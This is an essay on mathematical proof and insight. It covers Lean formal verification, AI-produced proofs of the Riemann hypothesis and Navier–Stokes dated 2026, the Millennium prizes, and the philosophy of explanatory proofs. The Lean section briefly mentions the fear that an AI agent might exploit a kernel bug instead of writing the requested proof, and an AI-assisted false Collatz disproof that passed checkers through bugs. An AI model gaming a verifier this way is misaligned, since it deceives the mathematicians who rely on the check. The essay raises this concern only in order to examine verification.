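# The value of insight in mathematical proof, and how prizes shape which results are pursued

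## What are a mathematical proof, a computer-checked proof and a prize problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered one million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. AI systems settled two of them in the autumn of 2026. One is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the other is the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the prime numbers. Computers have checked both proofs, but as of December 2026 mathematicians are still trying to understand them.

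### Informal and formal proofs

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have reason to believe but have not proved. Once proved, it becomes a theorem. A proof is a chain of deductions that begins with axioms, the few assumptions mathematicians accept without argument, and ends with the statement. Long proofs rely on lemmas, smaller statements that need proofs of their own. A single lemma can take from hours to weeks to prove, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*.

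Nearly all the proofs in journals and textbooks are informal. The author writes in a natural language mixed with symbols and leaves out whatever a trained reader can supply. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author might write the numbers as m + m and n + n and state that their sum is (m + n) + (m + n). Nobody would ask the author to justify reordering the terms, which readers do without noticing. Research papers leave out much larger steps, and occasionally a mistake in one of them goes unnoticed.

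A formal proof has no gaps of this kind. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that people leave it to software. Even with software, formal proofs took an enormous amount of work until recently. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its systems had written in 11 days.

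### What Lean checks

Most of the formal proofs of 2026 are written in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as both a programming language and a proof assistant, which is a tool for writing precise definitions, statements and formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its mathematical library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count, and anyone writing a new proof can cite them.

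Someone first writes the theorem in Lean's language, where every term needs a definition. "Even", for instance, means "equal to k + k for some k". Next comes the proof script, a series of commands that supply the argument. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, m + m and n + n, is even, the script would give m + n as the required k and cite library theorems that permit the reordering. Lean then runs the script and produces a proof object, a complete record of the derivation in Lean's underlying logic. Finally, a small program called the kernel checks that record and accepts or rejects it. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that the commands in the script can be arbitrarily elaborate and buggy, because nothing counts as proved until the kernel has accepted the finished object.

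A proof can pass Lean's check and still depend on something unproved. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and fill it in later. It also lets them add axioms, including false ones. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. An ordinary proof should depend on no axioms beyond three standard ones, including the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use routinely.

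Code from a stranger or an AI system calls for more suspicion. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to deceive. For both, it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes a file containing the theorem's statement but no proof. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off part of the computer, confirms that its statement and every definition involved match the trusted version, and passes the exported proof to several independently written kernels.

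The reason for using several kernels became clear in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. (Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat; the conjecture is that you always reach 1.) The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, yet nanoda, the main outside checker, also accepted it. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a lesson against independent checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, pointed out that Kumar's proof needed unrelated bugs in two programs, and that the copy of nanoda that accepted it was a week old and lacked a fix the developers had already made. On this account,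 an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the false proof, which considerably weakens Paulson's argument.

Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the report. By October, de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) had announced con-leche, a kernel that comes with a formal proof of its own consistency, assuming set theory is consistent. A second version, con-ron, is written in another programming language to guard against faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the AI system that wrote con-leche, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people feared an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a kernel bug than to write the requested proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unprompted.

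Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. According to Sutherland's log from that day, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), all 175,187 files compiled without an error, the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and nanoda accepted the full proof in under half an hour. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Several kernels, two of them verified, accepted the proof, which leaves no serious doubt about its logic.

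### What the check leaves to people

Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they meant, as its manual explicitly says. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, gives a two-line version that looks right and compiles. But Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false and therefore unprovable. The opposite mistake, a statement that is too easy, is more dangerous, because then a proof exists and Lean will accept it. A statement's name doesn't guarantee its meaning either, since anyone can label a formula "TheRiemannHypothesis", as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns.

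A person who reads Lean can spot the missing condition in two lines of code. Other statements are harder to check. When Xena's post appeared in November 2026, a draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions that Mathlib lacked. The Riemann hypothesis was easier. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how a formal statement of it was added to Mathlib, well before there was a proof to check. Experts in both Lean and number theory have since vetted that statement. Alpöge's proof therefore had to prove a statement that other people had written.

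It also matters which theorem the code proves. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper has a proof of an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

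Even when the formal theorem is exactly right, the computer check applies only to the formal proof. An AI system translating a paper's English argument into Lean may repair a faulty step or take another route, and Lean will still accept the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They find that the Lean version does not correspond to the written one. This does not make the theorem less secure, but readers cannot rely on the computer check to confirm each step in the paper.

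### Verdict and insight

From here on, "verdict" means only the information that a statement is true or false. Insight is anything else people can learn from a proof, such as why the result holds and which methods will work on other problems.

A chessboard puzzle shows the difference between proving a result and seeing why it is true. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, 62 squares remain. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover them? A computer can try every arrangement and find that none works, which is a valid proof that the answer is no. The colours of the squares give another proof, which also shows why. Each domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The same argument works for a board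 of a thousand squares by a thousand, or when any other two squares of matching colour are removed, while the computer would have to start its search again for each of these.

The number theorist Daniel Litt told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that what he mostly wants from mathematics is to "understand what's true and why it's true". A Lean check shows that a result is true, but not why. The Lean and Mathlib communities had full confidence in the Riemann proof within a day, and when they announced this, they also said they looked forward to the work that would explain its new ideas.

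### Two kinds of prize

Prizes for mathematics come in two main forms. With an inducement prize, the sponsor names a result in advance and promises to pay for it. The Millennium Prizes work this way, though the Clay Institute pays only after publication, a waiting period and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Paris Académie des Sciences ran competitions on set topics from 1719, as Jeremy Gray recounts in an essay in Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, *The Millennium Prize Problems*. With a recognition prize, a jury rewards existing work that it judges valuable, whether or not anyone asked for it beforehand. The Fields Medal is the best-known example in mathematics.

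The same research can earn both kinds of prize. Grigori Perelman was awarded the Fields Medal in 2006 for his contributions to the theory behind his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and the Millennium Prize in 2010 for the proof itself, but he declined both.

### The seven Millennium problems

The Clay Institute announced its list of prize problems in Paris on 24 May 2000. It divided a seven-million-dollar fund equally among the problems and set no time limit for solving them.

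- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture offers a way to tell whether an equation of a certain cubic type has finitely or infinitely many solutions in fractions.
- The Hodge conjecture is that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes of the same sort inside it.
- The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions or can break down.
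- The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer that can check a solution quickly can always find one quickly too.
- The Poincaré conjecture identifies the three-dimensional sphere by a simple property of the loops inside it.
- The Riemann hypothesis places the important zeros of one particular function on a single line.
- The Yang–Mills problem is to give a theory from particle physics a rigorous mathematical basis and prove that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

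The Poincaré conjecture extends a fact about surfaces to three-dimensional spaces. You can always slide a rubber band along the surface of a ball until it shrinks to a point, but on a doughnut, a band that passes through the hole gets stuck. If we ignore stretching and bending, the sphere is the only finite surface without an edge on which every loop shrinks to a point. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether every three-dimensional space that is finite, has no edge and lets every loop shrink to a point is a stretched or bent copy of the three-dimensional sphere. That sphere is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre in four-dimensional space. Perelman proved that the answer is yes in papers of 2002 and 2003, building on Richard Hamilton's Ricci flow, a method that gradually evens out the curvature of a space. This is still the only Millennium Prize Problem for which the Clay Institute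 has awarded the prize.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to a fluid that does not compress:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side gives the effects of internal friction, whose strength is ν, of differences in the pressure p, and of any outside force f. The second equation keeps the volume of each parcel constant. Suppose the fluid starts out moving smoothly, with no jumps or kinks in its velocity. The question is whether the motion stays smooth for ever or can reach a blowup, in which some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Under Charles Fefferman's official description, a proof of any one of four statements is enough to solve the problem. Two are that smooth solutions always exist when there is no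 outside force, one for infinite space and one for a space that repeats periodically. The other two, again one for each kind of space, are that solutions can break down when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's proof of September 2026 establishes a breakdown with such a force.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function. For large enough s it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

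and there is a standard way to extend it to every complex number s except 1. (A complex number has two parts, real and imaginary, and so marks a point in a plane.) The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to show. It has infinitely many other zeros, and the hypothesis is that all of them have real part exactly 1/2, so that they lie on one vertical line in the plane.

Number theorists care where these zeros are because their positions determine how evenly the primes are spread among the whole numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the usual formula for estimating the count gives about 78,628, roughly 130 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in estimating the number of primes up to x is never much more than √x times the logarithm of x. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this is the best possible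 limit on the error. Alpöge's proof covers the hypothesis and its extension to a wider family of functions, and was released only as Lean code, with no written version of the argument for people to read.

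## What does a proof give besides the verdict that a theorem is true?

Alpöge's code established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean to find out why. How much this matters depends on what mathematicians want from a proof, which they and philosophers had debated for decades before the machine proofs arrived. The best-known writers on the subject held that the verdict is the smaller part of what a proof gives. Their case is strong, but some of them overstate it, because knowing that a theorem is true is useful even without knowing why.

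### An oracle for every question

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, the philosopher of mathematics Yehuda Rav (1999) imagined an oracle called PYTHIAGORA that could instantly and correctly tell anyone whether a mathematical statement is true. Would mathematicians still have anything to do if such an oracle existed?

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (February 2026), the philosopher James Owen Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson discuss this thought experiment and quote Rav's view that the essence of mathematics lies in "inventing methods, tools, strategies and concepts for solving problems". People mostly invent these while looking for proofs. If the oracle made looking unnecessary, the inventing might stop too, so Weatherall and Wolfson take Rav to be predicting the doom of mathematics. The mathematics educator Michael de Villiers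 (2003), in *הוכחה* ("Proof"), instead concludes from Rav that people would carry on proving things, since it often hardly matters whether a given conjecture is true. Both readings depend on Rav's claim that the search for a proof produces things a verdict doesn't contain.

De Villiers gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved it when Rav wrote, but the attempts had already produced important new theories. One of them is modern sieve theory, which estimates how many numbers are left after you cross out the multiples of small primes. Around 1920 Viggo Brun used a sieve to prove that every large enough even number is the sum of two numbers with at most nine prime factors each. This result is much weaker than Goldbach's conjecture. The oracle would have told Brun whether the conjecture is true, but it would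 not have given him sieve methods, which number theorists have used ever since on unrelated problems.

The thought experiment is complicated by the fact that people could ask the oracle about much more than famous conjectures. They could test every lemma before trying to prove it, and they could even extract proofs. "Goldbach's conjecture has a formal proof shorter than a million symbols" is itself a mathematical statement, and so is "one of those proofs begins with the letter A". If a proof that short exists, enough questions of this kind would reveal all of it. The questioner would then have a complete formal proof without knowing why it works. Number theorists were in roughly this position when Alpöge released the Riemann code. Rav's argument still holds with a small change. The oracle could supply proofs as well as verdicts, but people would still have to find the ideas in them.

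Rav concludes that mathematical knowledge is in ordinary proofs, which contain far more than the theorems that summarise them. A review of *Why do we prove theorems?* in the database zbMATH states the position more bluntly, describing theorems as mainly tags for finding one's way around the proofs.

### Proving what everyone already knows

Mathematicians often keep working on a theorem after somebody has proved it, so they must want more from a proof than the verdict. Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there are infinitely many primes, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematicians Re-Prove What They Already Know* (2023) calls proving it again a curiously popular pastime. The logician John Dawson (2000), in *Why Do We Re-Prove Theorems?*, suggested that this habit is evidence for Rav's view. Avigad (2006) similarly argues in *Mathematical Method and Proof* that it is hard to explain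 why mathematicians so often consider a new proof of an old theorem important if, as traditionally thought, a proof's main purpose is to guarantee that the theorem is true.

Two proofs of Euclid's theorem, which states that there are infinitely many primes, show what a second proof can add. Euclid's argument starts with any finite list of primes. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list of primes can be complete.

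Leonhard Euler found a different argument in the eighteenth century, using the sum that defines the zeta function. For every s greater than 1,

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = the product, over all primes p, of 1/(1 − 1/pˢ)

The two sides are equal because every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way, so multiplying out the right side produces each term on the left once. As s falls towards 1, the left side grows without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite. If there were only finitely many primes, the right side would stay finite. So there must be infinitely many primes.

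Euler's method proves the same theorem as Euclid's, and with a little extra work it also shows that the sum of the reciprocals of the primes, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + …, is infinite. The corresponding sum for the square numbers, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is only about 1.645. In this sense primes are more plentiful than squares, which Euclid's argument doesn't indicate. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet adapted Euler's method to prove, among other things, that infinitely many primes end in 7. Riemann's work on the zeta function began from the formula Euler used.

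A second proof can guard against a mistake in the first. This is a good explanation for why mathematicians re-prove some long and difficult theorems, but nobody doubts Euclid's. People who re-prove theorems clearly want something besides verdicts, but this doesn't establish that mathematicians are mostly interested in proofs, as the philosophy blog post *Re-proving theorems, and the trouble with incorrect proofs of true statements* (2013) concludes. They may want verdicts just as much, and many would probably choose the answer to a great open question over a new proof of a known result.

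### Four proofs of Szemerédi's theorem

*What is good mathematics?* (Tao, 2007) lists 21 things that mathematicians might mean by "good mathematics". They include solving a major problem, inventing a tool, discovering an unexpected phenomenon, writing a clear explanation and getting every detail right. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, thinks a field can go into decline if mathematicians pursue one or two of these and neglect the rest. One of his hypothetical examples is a field in which they solve unrelated problems by ad hoc methods, with no theme to connect them.

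Tao's main example is a theorem about arithmetic progressions, which are evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. In 1936 Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers must contain progressions of every length. The share can be as small as one in a million, as long as it does not shrink to zero as you count higher. Klaus Roth proved this for progressions of length three in 1953, and Endre Szemerédi proved it for every length in 1975.

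That settled the question, but mathematicians went on to find three more proofs by very different methods, and each gave them something new.

| Proof | Method | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Szemerédi, 1975 | Direct combinatorics | The regularity lemma, which approximates any huge network by a simple model and has uses across graph theory and computer science |
| Furstenberg, 1977 | Ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run | Many stronger theorems, including versions in higher dimensions, some of which still had no elementary proof in 2007 |
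| Gowers, 2001 | Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves | Much better estimates of how far you must count before a progression has to appear |
| Several mathematicians, 2000s | Hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points | A route to the theorem that ignores almost all the arithmetic |

None of the four proofs could handle the primes, which become too rare. Primes make up 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 but under 8 per cent of those up to a million, and the share keeps falling towards zero. Ben Green and Tao placed the primes inside a larger set that behaves much like a random one. The primes make up a positive share of that set, and Green and Tao drew on the Fourier, hypergraph and ergodic methods to show that progressions must then appear, as they would among the whole numbers. This proved that the primes contain progressions of every length. The larger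 set came from a paper that Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım had retracted because of an unrelated error.

If Erdős and Turán had learned in 1936 only that their conjecture was true, they would have had none of these methods. But Green and Tao's argument also uses Szemerédi's theorem itself, and for that step any valid proof would have been enough, even one that nobody understood. The history of the theorem Tao picked shows how much proofs can give, but few theorems have a similar history.

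### Thurston's two fields

William Thurston, a Fields medallist who worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, cared more about what people can do with mathematical methods than about the stock of methods itself. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) proposes that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, instead of how they prove theorems. He compares the usual view to the mistake of a beginner with computers who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then realises that the list isn't what they wanted. He thinks the computer proof of the four colour theorem, on colouring maps, similarly disappointed people because they believed the result but still wanted to understand it.

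For Thurston, understanding a piece of mathematics largely means having several ways to think about it. The derivative of a function, for instance, is the slope of a tangent line, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and the result of a set of rules for manipulating symbols. Each way of thinking makes different problems look easy. He warns that the differences between them start to disappear when someone translates them all into a precise formal definition.

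Thurston's best evidence is his own career. He began with foliations, which divide a space into layers, and quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems. He published the most important of them in a dense style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". Students stopped entering it, although plenty of interesting questions remained.

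When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he changed how he worked. He sent notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, explained the background ideas, and was slow to publish proofs of all his results. The field was thriving when he wrote "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". He had proved an important part of the geometrization conjecture, which describes the standard geometric pieces that make up three-dimensional spaces, but he concluded that people had most needed his way of thinking. He also predicted that a full proof would probably not extend his own, and Perelman's proof did take a different approach, using Ricci flow.

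This is one person's account of two fields that also differed in other ways. For example, the study of three-dimensional spaces had the Poincaré conjecture to attract people. Thurston gives a second reason why mathematicians left foliations, which is that they want credit for theorems and he was leaving them too few to prove.

People who quote Thurston's essay often forget its context, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical Mathematics*, had argued for a clearer division between speculation and proof. They described Thurston's geometrization theorem as a grand insight with "beautiful but insufficient hints" in place of a fully published proof, so he was defending his own work in the essay.

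Thurston wrote that mathematical knowledge is held mainly by a community of people, and that written documents only support it. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, which experts believed because of its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, replied that in December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. The proof had a serious gap, which Wiles closed in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor. The experts had been right to trust the strategy, but understanding it had not been enough to reveal the gap. Jaffe and Quinn added that a mathematician as powerful as Thurston, surrounded by other experts, can get by on conversation, but most people have to rely on the literature.

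Neither side in this exchange thought that verdicts were enough. Jaffe and Quinn valued written proofs partly because they supply techniques for other problems.

### What a bare verdict is good for

Thurston himself allows that people sometimes need a result only "so that they can quote it and rely on it". The Riemann hypothesis is a good example. For over a century, number theorists have been proving theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". A proof of the hypothesis would remove the "if" from all of them, whether or not anyone understood the proof.

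In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved one such theorem, a precise version of the limit on the error in estimating the number of primes. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x. The standard estimate of this number is the logarithmic integral, li(x). It relies on the fact that about one in every log t of the numbers near t is prime, where log is the natural logarithm, and it adds up 1/log t over all t up to x. Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

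|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · log x / (8π)

where the π on the right is the usual 3.14159…

If x is 10¹², or a trillion, its square root is 1,000,000 and its logarithm is about 27.63. Since 8π is about 25.13, the bound is 1,000,000 × 27.63 / 25.13, or about 1.1 million. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, so the estimate is off by at most about one part in 34,000. The actual error is only 38,263.

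People have counted the primes exactly at this size, so nobody needs a guarantee here. It becomes useful when x is too large for counting. At x = 10¹⁰⁰ the estimate is about 4.4 × 10⁹⁷ and Schoenfeld's bound is about 9.2 × 10⁵⁰, so roughly the first 46 digits of the estimate are reliable. Until the hypothesis was proved in November 2026, this guarantee depended on assuming it.

Mathematicians care enough about such assumptions to spend years removing them. In 1997 Jean-Marc Deshouillers and three colleagues proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Harald Helfgott kept working on the problem and in 2013 announced a proof without the assumption.

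A verdict can also save people from wasting their time. Erdős and Turán made several conjectures about progressions, and Felix Behrend disproved the most ambitious one by constructing fairly large sets in which no three numbers are evenly spaced. As Tao explains, the disproof ruled out a class of simple methods for proving the weaker conjectures, since those methods would have proved the false one too. To draw that conclusion, you only need to know that the ambitious conjecture is false.

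How much a verdict is worth depends on the statement. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine producing a valid but incomprehensible proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important. This is convincing for Fermat because very little follows from the theorem itself. Wiles's proof mattered because it established a deep connection between elliptic curves and modular forms, on which number theorists have built ever since. Many more results depend on the Riemann hypothesis, so an incomprehensible proof of it would be worth considerably more, even though it would leave people just as ignorant of why the statement is true.

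### Value without correctness, and correctness without value

Weatherall and Wolfson make the most ambitious argument against judging proofs by their correctness. They dispute what philosophers call the standard view, on which an ordinary proof is good because someone could, in principle, turn it into a formal one. They call a proof correct if it can be formalized in this way, and say it has epistemic value if it does what mathematicians need proofs to do. They argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

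They give two reasons why it is not sufficient. One is that a correct proof can have a pointless conclusion. A program could go on forever proving what particular nine-digit numbers add up to, and nobody would learn anything. This is true, but it matters little for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians considered interesting long before any machine worked on it.

The other reason is that a proof no human can understand does not, in their view, contribute to what mathematicians are doing. Yet they also grant that knowing a theorem is true can be valuable because it helps in proving others. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if Schoenfeld's bound is a contribution to number theory, then a proof of the hypothesis it assumes must be one too, however obscure. Their argument shows that a correct proof may teach nobody anything except that the theorem is true, but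 not that such a proof contributes nothing.

The obvious way to show that correctness isn't necessary would be to find a proof that mathematicians accept but cannot formalise. Weatherall and Wolfson don't try, because they doubt it is possible. If mathematicians accepted such a proof, logicians would invent a new formal system to accommodate it. Weatherall and Wolfson instead make three weaker claims.

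No single formal system is enough for all of mathematics. For example, Gerhard Gentzen proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction, and Kurt Gödel had shown that this cannot be proved from those axioms alone. But a defender of the standard view can accept this, since the view requires only that each proof fit into some formal system.

Next they observe that mathematicians accept new results without formalising them, and almost never use formalisation to settle a dispute over a new technique. This was a fair description when the paper appeared in February 2026, but by November there was a major exception. Mathematicians had no informal argument to judge for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and became confident in it because Lean and other checkers had accepted it.

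The third and most interesting claim is that wrong proofs can be extremely valuable. While founding the field now called algebraic topology, Henri Poincaré asserted that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if a certain algebraic description of its holes matches the sphere's. He then found a counterexample, a space built from a dodecahedron, and replaced his claim with the question about shrinking loops that became the Poincaré conjecture. Work on that conjecture and its relatives led to several Fields Medals. Gottlob Frege's flawed attempt to derive mathematics from logic also proved valuable. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it as the last volume was going to press, and a generation of logicians worked on repairs that helped to create modern set theory.

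These examples show that a failed proof can produce insight, but both errors became fruitful only after someone found them. Poincaré's false claim led to a better question because he learned it was false, and Frege's system did so because Russell proved it contradictory. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves accept that justifying a belief ultimately takes a correct argument. They also chose famous successes. They insist that such cases are not wildly unusual, but they don't estimate how many errors only wasted people's time.

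More broadly, they view formal logic as a mathematical model of how mathematicians reason. They compare it with an engineer's model of the strains in a bridge, which helps find weak points but doesn't hold the bridge up. The comparison seems right for Euclid's proof, which convinced people for two thousand years before anyone formalised it. It fits the Riemann proof badly, because there the formal proof is the only reason to believe the theorem.

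### Is insight just a matter of taste?

People can disagree about how much they learned from a proof, even though the truth of its verdict doesn't depend on the reader. Tao concedes, with thanks to the mathematician Gil Kalai, that most of the qualities on his list are somewhat subjective, with rigour the notable exception. Thurston's experience at a 1980 workshop is further evidence of this subjectivity. He could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour, and for other parts it was the reverse.

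Thurston's experience suggests that what a proof teaches depends on what the reader already knows. This doesn't make it a matter of taste, because you can find out whether an analyst can follow an argument after an hour and then use it on a different problem. You can also find out whether a whole field has learned from a proof. Szemerédi's regularity lemma turned up in one area after another, and even a mathematician who found his proof ugly would have to admit that.

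This test is slow, however. Nobody in 1975 could have listed the future uses of the regularity lemma, and Tao accepts that many of the qualities he values are hard to measure without hindsight. So any judgement about the insight in a proof only weeks old is partly a guess.

Deciding which uses count is also partly a matter of taste. If a method is valuable because it leads to more mathematics, someone has to judge whether that mathematics is worth having. Weatherall and Wolfson would ultimately answer by pointing to connections with the natural and social worlds. That answer works better for the regularity lemma, which computer scientists use, than for progressions in the primes, which have no obvious practical use. The sceptic is right that some taste remains, but verdicts have the same problem, since someone has to decide which questions deserve an answer.

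### Could machines do the understanding?

Suppose an AI system extracts a method from one proof and uses it in the next. It would keep producing the new methods and theorems that Rav and Tao want, without any person understanding them. Would anything be missing?

Weatherall and Wolfson hold that even a perfectly sound AI proof has value only insofar as it sets mathematicians thinking, and they call the text itself "essentially sterile". They argue that a language model works from a fixed record of past mathematics, whereas mathematicians' sense of what is interesting keeps changing. They add that even a continually updated system would pose and prove theorems for the wrong reasons.

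The point about changing interests may be correct, but we can't test it with the Millennium results, because people had posed both questions long before. Weatherall and Wolfson, summarising Rav, also remark that automated provers cannot have new ideas at all. That now looks wrong, since the Lean and Mathlib communities credited the Riemann proof with new ideas nine months later. The argument about the wrong reasons depends on defining mathematics as a human activity, so anyone who rejects that definition has no reason to accept the conclusion.

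A more practical reason for people to keep understanding mathematics is that somebody has to choose the questions and notice when a formal statement fails to capture the intended one. But this mainly requires understanding definitions and statements. A person can know exactly what the Riemann hypothesis says without knowing why it is true.

If insight is valuable only as a means to further theorems, a machine that could reuse its own methods might supply most of that value. But Thurston also wanted insight for its own sake. He wrote of the "real joy" in learning ways of thinking that explain and simplify, and a machine cannot have that joy on someone else's behalf. A person who wants to know why the primes are spread so evenly does not gain that understanding just because a computer has worked it out.

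## What makes one proof explain more than another?

The first n odd numbers always add up to n²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. This theorem has two well-known short proofs, and many people feel that only one of them shows why the total is a square. An explanatory proof shows why its theorem is true as well as that it is true. Philosophers have used this theorem and others like it to work out what makes a proof explanatory, but they disagree even about this simple case.

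### Two proofs about odd numbers

One proof uses mathematical induction, a method for proving that a statement holds for every whole number from 1 upwards. You first prove the statement for 1, then prove that if it holds for any number n, it also holds for n + 1. Since it holds for 1, it holds for 2, and therefore for 3, and so on.

We can prove by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The claim holds for n = 1 because 1 = 1². Now suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, so the new total is n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)².

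The other proof is a drawing. Start with a single cell and wrap an L-shaped layer of 3 cells around two of its sides to make a 2 by 2 square. A layer of 5 cells turns that into a 3 by 3 square, and a layer of 7 makes it 4 by 4. Here each cell shows the number of its layer:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

Layer k has k cells along the bottom and k up the side, with one corner cell in common. That makes 2k − 1 cells, which is the k-th odd number. An n by n square consists of the first n layers, so the first n odd numbers add up to n².

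In *Explanation in Mathematics*, a survey of the philosophical debate, D'Alessandro accepts that the induction is sound but thinks its algebra "gives no clue" about what odd numbers have to do with squares. Yet both proofs depend on the same equation, n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². In the induction it is a line of school algebra, while the drawing shows the 2n + 1 cells that turn an n-by-n square into an (n + 1)-by-(n + 1) square.

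The proofs also differ in what a reader can do next. Someone who has learned induction can test other formulas once somebody has guessed them. For example, a few lines of algebra will confirm that the first n square numbers add up to n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6, and they would fail for a wrong guess.

A reader can use the drawing to discover formulas. Cutting a 2 by 2 square out of a 5 by 5 square leaves three layers, so 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 − 4. The layers added to a 1 by 2 rectangle contain 4, 6 and 8 cells, so the first n even numbers add up to n(n + 1). In three dimensions, the layers of a growing cube contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 small cubes, which add up to 64, or 4³. But induction also works for statements that nobody knows how to draw.

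### Steiner's characterising property

Mark Steiner began the modern debate with a paper in 1978. On his account, an explanatory proof relies on a characterising property, one that distinguishes an object from the others in its family. The reader must also be able to see that the theorem depends on this property. If you replace the object with another from the same family, the theorem should fail or change in a way you can follow.

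One of Steiner's examples is a proof that √2 is not a fraction. If √2 were equal to a/b, then a² would equal 2b². When you break a square number into primes, each prime appears an even number of times. So the prime 2 appears an even number of times in a² but an odd number of times in 2b², and the two cannot be equal. The same argument works for √3, using the prime 3. It breaks down for √4, as it should because √4 is 2. The 4 contributes two 2s, so the count stays even.

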